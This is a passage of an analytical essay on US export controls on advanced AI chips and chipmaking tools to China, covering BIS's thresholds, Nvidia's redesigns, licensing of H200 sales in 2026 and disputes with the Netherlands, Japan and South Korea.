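The A800 failed the first test. The second test covers chips that are split up to stay under the first test's limit. Suppose Nvidia had split an A100 design in half and sold the halves separately. Each would score 2,496, well under the 4,800 limit, and a buyer could recombine them in a server. But each would also have half the area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and BIS would still control it.

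| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 rules | October 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| Half an A100 (hypothetical) | 2,496 | 300 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

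BIS also created a middle band of less powerful data-center chips, starting at a score of 2,400 for low-density chips. Exporters could notify BIS of some of these sales, and BIS then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the band. Its connection was faster than the A100's, but this was no longer an obstacle because BIS had dropped its test of connection speed.

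Kendler's updated thresholds fixed the problem they were meant to fix, but Nvidia designed around them again. This will probably happen with any published threshold, since companies can read it and design around it. The alternative is to leave more to official discretion, which is open to Thornton's complaint that companies should not have to interpret "the spirit of the law".

### Complaints that BIS was too lenient

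Industry objected that the rules went too far, but members of Congress from both parties wanted them to be stricter. The Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain "technological edge" over Chinese military* (2023) contains a July letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo from the committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, and senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi. They called the October 2022 rules a landmark but said Chinese companies had found legal workarounds. They asked BIS to lower the limit of 600 gigabytes per second and to look at Chinese companies renting computing power through the cloud.

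The October 2023 update did more than they had asked on chips and less on cloud computing. BIS required licenses to send controlled chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that someone else owned. Kendler asked the public for ideas about this in November 2023, but BIS did not issue a rule on it until November 2026.

In a 61-page report on December 7, 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of approving sensitive exports to China too readily, putting American companies' business interests first and being slow to punish violations, according to Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023). These charges concerned the bureau's licensing and enforcement as a whole, and BIS could approve plenty of less advanced technology while almost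 certainly refusing a license for an A100. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that BIS was lax, since companies choose what to apply for.

Five days later Kendler appeared before one of that committee's subcommittees, but WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders* reports no question about AI chips. Members mostly asked about BIS's removal of a Chinese police forensic institute from the Entity List. BIS had listed the institute in 2020 for its part in the repression of Uighurs, and had taken it off to get Chinese help against the fentanyl trade. "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter," the chairman, Brian Mast, told her. Members also asked about firearms exports and the bureau's budget.

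The case of the forensic institute is relevant to Kendler's account of motive. She said openly that the listing had been "inhibiting the counter narcotics action" the government wanted. BIS had given up a human rights control in exchange for a diplomatic benefit. That fits her formula of "national security and foreign policy", but it shows how much "foreign policy" can cover.

### Chip licensing since 2025

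The Trump administration has since both tightened and loosened chip licensing. It began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and told Nvidia in July that it would grant them. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue.

BIS put this into effect on January 15, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The processing performance limit is more than four times the one Kendler had defended. The exporter must certify that American customers will not face delays, and shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold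 for use in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before each shipment. Chinese buyers must keep prohibited users, including military ones, from using the chips remotely. The government collects its share through a separate 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Howell defends the sales by arguing that they don't reduce the supply to American customers. The H200 and Nvidia's newest chips use different manufacturing and packaging processes, so making fewer of one would not yield more of the other. He also thinks officials should not direct a private company's production. Even if he is right about manufacturing, he doesn't address Kendler's argument, which was about what China's military could do with the chips. Howell himself objects that the controls have become a source of revenue and leverage in trade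 talks, and an official could hardly claim that a policy with a 25 percent charge involves no economic considerations.

Mast, who by then chaired the full House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the first detailed figures on November 19, 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had applied to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Together with Baidu and the carmaker BYD, they accounted for about 31 percent of the approved chips, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

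These numbers led Chris McGuire, a former US official, to doubt that Commerce had conducted "any serious national security review". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, replied that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, which did not look indiscriminate to him. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), which quotes both, adds that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses. Still, every application listed the risk of diversion as low, which is difficult to believe of 3.4 million chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

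China seems to have received far fewer chips than BIS approved, partly because it did not want them. Chinese customs officials told agents in January that H200s were not permitted, and the government steered companies toward domestic chips. In July Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping them, but did not give a reason (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

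Washington has meanwhile begun to tighten export controls again. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for advanced chips in foreign data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule addresses a gap that Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi pointed out in 2023. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding three export control bills to the annual defense bill. One of them would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). BIS could still license the H200 case by case, but Congress would have 30 days to block a license.

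## Her case for acting before allies agreed

In her first public remarks in office, in January 2022, Kendler said she planned to prioritize multilateral controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Drafting Foundational Tech Rules, Prioritizing Multilateral Controls, New BIS Official Says* (2022). Nine months later she issued rules that no other government had joined. Foreign Affairs' *The Return of Export Controls* (2023) contrasts this with the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when 37 other governments limited high-tech exports alongside the United States.

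### "Damming half the river"

In September 2023 Kendler told exporters in Frankfurt that controls by the United States alone are like "damming half the river", because other suppliers probably sell equivalent technology. She credited the phrase to Eric Hirschhorn, who headed BIS under President Obama (*Remarks as Prepared for Delivery by Assistant Secretary Kendler*, 2023), and used it again at Stanford and before Congress. "Multilateral coordination is crucial to export controls, full stop," she told senators in July 2024, as MeriTalk reported.

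When the United States restricts exports before its allies do, the buyer may get the technology anyway and an American company may lose the sale. Hirschhorn (2019), in *Statement of Eric L. Hirschhorn*, warned senators of both risks. He said tight American controls had already encouraged foreign competition in machine tools, commercial space technology and thermal imaging. If the United States stopped selling China older chips, China would buy them elsewhere. Many countries make older chips, but the October 2022 rules concerned the newest ones, which have far fewer suppliers.

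Kendler sometimes described allied controls as more necessary than her own policy implied. In May 2023 she testified that export controls "can only be effective when other technology producers implement comparable controls". But in the same testimony she said the October 2022 rules were already having an impact, two months before the first comparable allied controls took effect.

### Why BIS did not wait

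At Stanford, Kendler reconciled the two positions mainly by arguing that the controls were urgent. The controls were not multilateral, she said, but the threat from China's military use of AI was serious enough that "we could not wait". She added that the United States could sometimes act effectively alone, where it dominated a technology or where its rules applied to foreign-made chips.

Waiting would have given Chinese chipmakers more time to buy equipment, which they were already doing as fast as they could because they expected controls, as Allen and Emily Benson explain in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. China's equipment imports later rose when the Netherlands and Japan announced controls well before enforcing them. Both announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan did not begin enforcement until July and the Netherlands until September.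 China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment that June and July, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from those two countries, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Isaac Goldston cite in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025).

These figures support Kendler on urgency, since a longer negotiation would have let Chinese companies stockpile American tools too. They also support her warning about the limits of acting alone, because Dutch and Japanese machines kept arriving for most of a year after the American rules took effect. Urgency was a good reason not to wait years for a formal agreement, but BIS may have been able to spend a few more months negotiating with the Netherlands and Japan, the two governments that mattered most. However, it had already consulted allies and could not know how long they would take.

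Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* took her remark to be about the October 2023 update. Her argument is weaker for that update, because BIS had already had a year to persuade allies to adopt similar controls.

### Tools made only in the United States

At the October 2022 briefing, Kendler said that the newly listed chipmaking tools were "only produced in the United States". Allen and Benson also found no foreign substitute for 11 types of equipment that BIS had listed, but they did not expect this to last if allies did not join the controls. Dutch and Japanese companies had avoided these products because developing them would cost billions of dollars and competition from the leading American companies would leave them little profit. Once BIS kept the American companies out of China, a Dutch or Japanese company could have had that market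 to itself. Allen and Benson thought China would probably need decades to replace the tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

Kendler's statement was therefore a fair description of the market in October 2022, but a poor basis for long-term policy. She recognized this at Stanford, saying that American dominance was rarer than some policymakers imagined and might not last.

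Her statement also applied only to the listed tools. Many of the other items that BIS had barred from advanced Chinese factories had foreign equivalents. In 2019, for example, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the main lithography machines.

### Chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands

Kendler's claim of "unique control" was about advanced chips made in Taiwan, which fell under the Foreign Direct Product Rule because factories there use American tools. Taiwan also said publicly that it would support enforcing the rule.

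BIS had much less control over Dutch lithography machines. The October 2022 versions of the rule did not cover foreign chipmaking equipment for Chinese factories outside the 28 listed parties. BIS could restrict American parts and stop American staff from servicing the machines, but otherwise the Dutch government decided whether ASML could sell them, and the Japanese government decided for its own toolmakers.

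The narrower reach of the 2022 controls was partly a choice. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any US-origin chip. Allen and Goldston note that BIS counted chips made with American machines as US-origin, which covers practically every chip in the world. BIS might have tried something similar in 2022, but it would have been claiming authority over Dutch and Japanese companies just as the United States was asking their governments for help.

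### The promise to go to Wassenaar

Kendler told exporters in October 2022 that BIS intended to propose the technical limits for the new tool controls to the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2023. Wassenaar is the main multilateral group for dual-use controls, and it can change its list only if every member agrees. Russia, a member, had invaded Ukraine almost eight months earlier. The law firm Steptoe doubted at the time that members would agree. In *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*, it suggested that an agreement among the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might be more realistic.

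In November 2023 Kendler told her Stanford audience that there was still no consensus. She said that Russia had "hampered" new controls on emerging technologies, and that the groups were slow and needed unanimity. She did not say whether the United States had ever submitted the proposal. In January 2024, however, she told a House subcommittee that Wassenaar's members had adopted 31 American proposals in three years. Those included removals and editorial changes as well as new controls.

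Her explanation of the failure is convincing, but she could have given most of it in 2022. Allen and Goldston add that a new Wassenaar control can take up to three years even in good conditions, and that the group's founding document forbids measures directed against any one state. Even if a proposal had succeeded, it would only have put the tools on a common list, and each government would still have decided whether to refuse sales to China.

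Kendler also said that some countries' laws allowed only controls that these multilateral groups had agreed to. That may be true of some countries, but the Netherlands and Japan could impose controls without such agreement. The Dutch government used an article of the EU's export control regulation that lets member states act alone for reasons of public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers cannot fully explain the delay, but they do not say whether poor American diplomacy or allied reluctance was more to blame.

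### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed to

The Dutch had reservations about the policy itself. Liesje Schreinemacher, then trade minister, said in November 2022 that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures one for one and would weigh its own security and economic interests. Clete Willems, a trade official in the first Trump White House, criticized the release of the rules as poorly coordinated. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China’s Chip Supply* calls early American estimates of how quickly allies would agree "wildly optimistic". Washington had to persuade allies that slowing China's progress in chips was urgent even where the use was purely commercial, a goal well beyond the usual aims of their export controls.

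Allen and Benson view the decision to move first much more favorably. They argue it showed allies that the United States would not ask them to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself. They call it a "major diplomatic gamble" that succeeded in late January 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and not to supply substitutes for the tools that American companies could no longer sell.

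An agreement in under four months is good evidence that acting alone did not drive these allies away, but weaker evidence that it persuaded them to join. The Dutch had been refusing licenses for extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and nobody knows what a joint announcement a few months later would have achieved.

The agreement also produced narrower controls than the American ones. The Dutch required licenses for chipmaking equipment they had not previously controlled, and Japan did the same for 23 types. Kevin Wolf, who once held Kendler's job, predicted three gaps in Senate testimony in February 2023:

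- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still support advanced chip factories in China.
- Neither country would restrict sales to particular Chinese companies as the Entity List does.
- Neither would have a specific control on supplying Chinese toolmakers.

Allen and Goldston found the same gaps two years later. They also noted that no ally had a real equivalent of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, and that Japan reportedly did not apply a presumption of denial. These gaps left American toolmakers at the disadvantage that the Semiconductor Industry Association complained of and that Kendler said unilateral controls would cause.

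### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

South Korea's problem was different because its two big memory chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, owned factories in China that depended on American equipment. Shortly after October 7, the Commerce Department gave South Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year authorizations to keep buying it. In February 2023, Estevez said the longer-term arrangement would probably cap how advanced their production in China could become.

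Kendler launched a working group on dual-use export controls in Seoul in late 2022 to share information and keep American controls compatible with stable supply chains and trade between the two countries. In October 2023 BIS updated the Validated End-User approvals for the companies' Chinese plants. Kendler backed the approvals because the plants supported the companies' worldwide operations and had passed a national security review. She also thought the approvals would keep the supply chain "secure and transparent".

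These were good reasons to spare an ally's factories, and a sudden loss of equipment would have hurt memory customers outside China. But the approvals did not align South Korea's controls with American ones. In December 2024, BIS applied its expanded rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The rule allowed for an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

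In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the approvals at the end of the year. Samsung and SK Hynix now need yearly licenses to install American equipment in China, according to Kommersant (2026), citing Reuters. The Commerce Department has said it will not license equipment to expand or upgrade the plants.

SK Hynix's factory in Dalian is an example. The company's American subsidiary, Solidigm, plans to spend about $45 billion on two memory plants in New York and wants to pay for them partly by producing more in Dalian. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026) reports that the department is holding up the licenses. SK Hynix says that installing tools in a cleanroom it built in 2023 would not count as expansion. In late October, Under Secretary Kessler held to the department's position, although the department had not formally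 refused them. The two sides were still negotiating a separate 2027 license for equipment to maintain the plant.

Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose investment it needs. The companies have begun to prepare for worse. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that they are raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027. They are also testing Chinese chipmaking tools that cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones, according to the Thai outlet bangkokbiznews (2026). The tests may not lead to orders, but if they do, an ally's factories will be supporting the toolmakers that the October 2022 rules were meant to hold back.

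### Allied controls in 2026

Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 update as a bet that partners would resist at first but eventually align. The bet has only partly succeeded. The Netherlands and Japan still restrict advanced chipmaking machines, and in June 2026 the Dutch joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate chip and AI supply chains. But that same week they were lobbying Washington against a bill that would restrict ASML (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

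The bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions on their equipment. The bill targets both immersion deep ultraviolet machines (the generation before extreme ultraviolet) and the servicing of machines already in China.

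The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 26 the current trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If Congress passes it anyway, the Dutch will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Reuters reporting cited in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The Dutch parliament has also written to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (*Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, The Hague Insider, 2026).

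Cold War experience is some reason to take this resistance seriously. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that such a system tends to cover more goods over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. Kendler had hoped to persuade allies to adopt similar controls under their own laws. The MATCH Act would instead widen the controls and leave allies less say over them.
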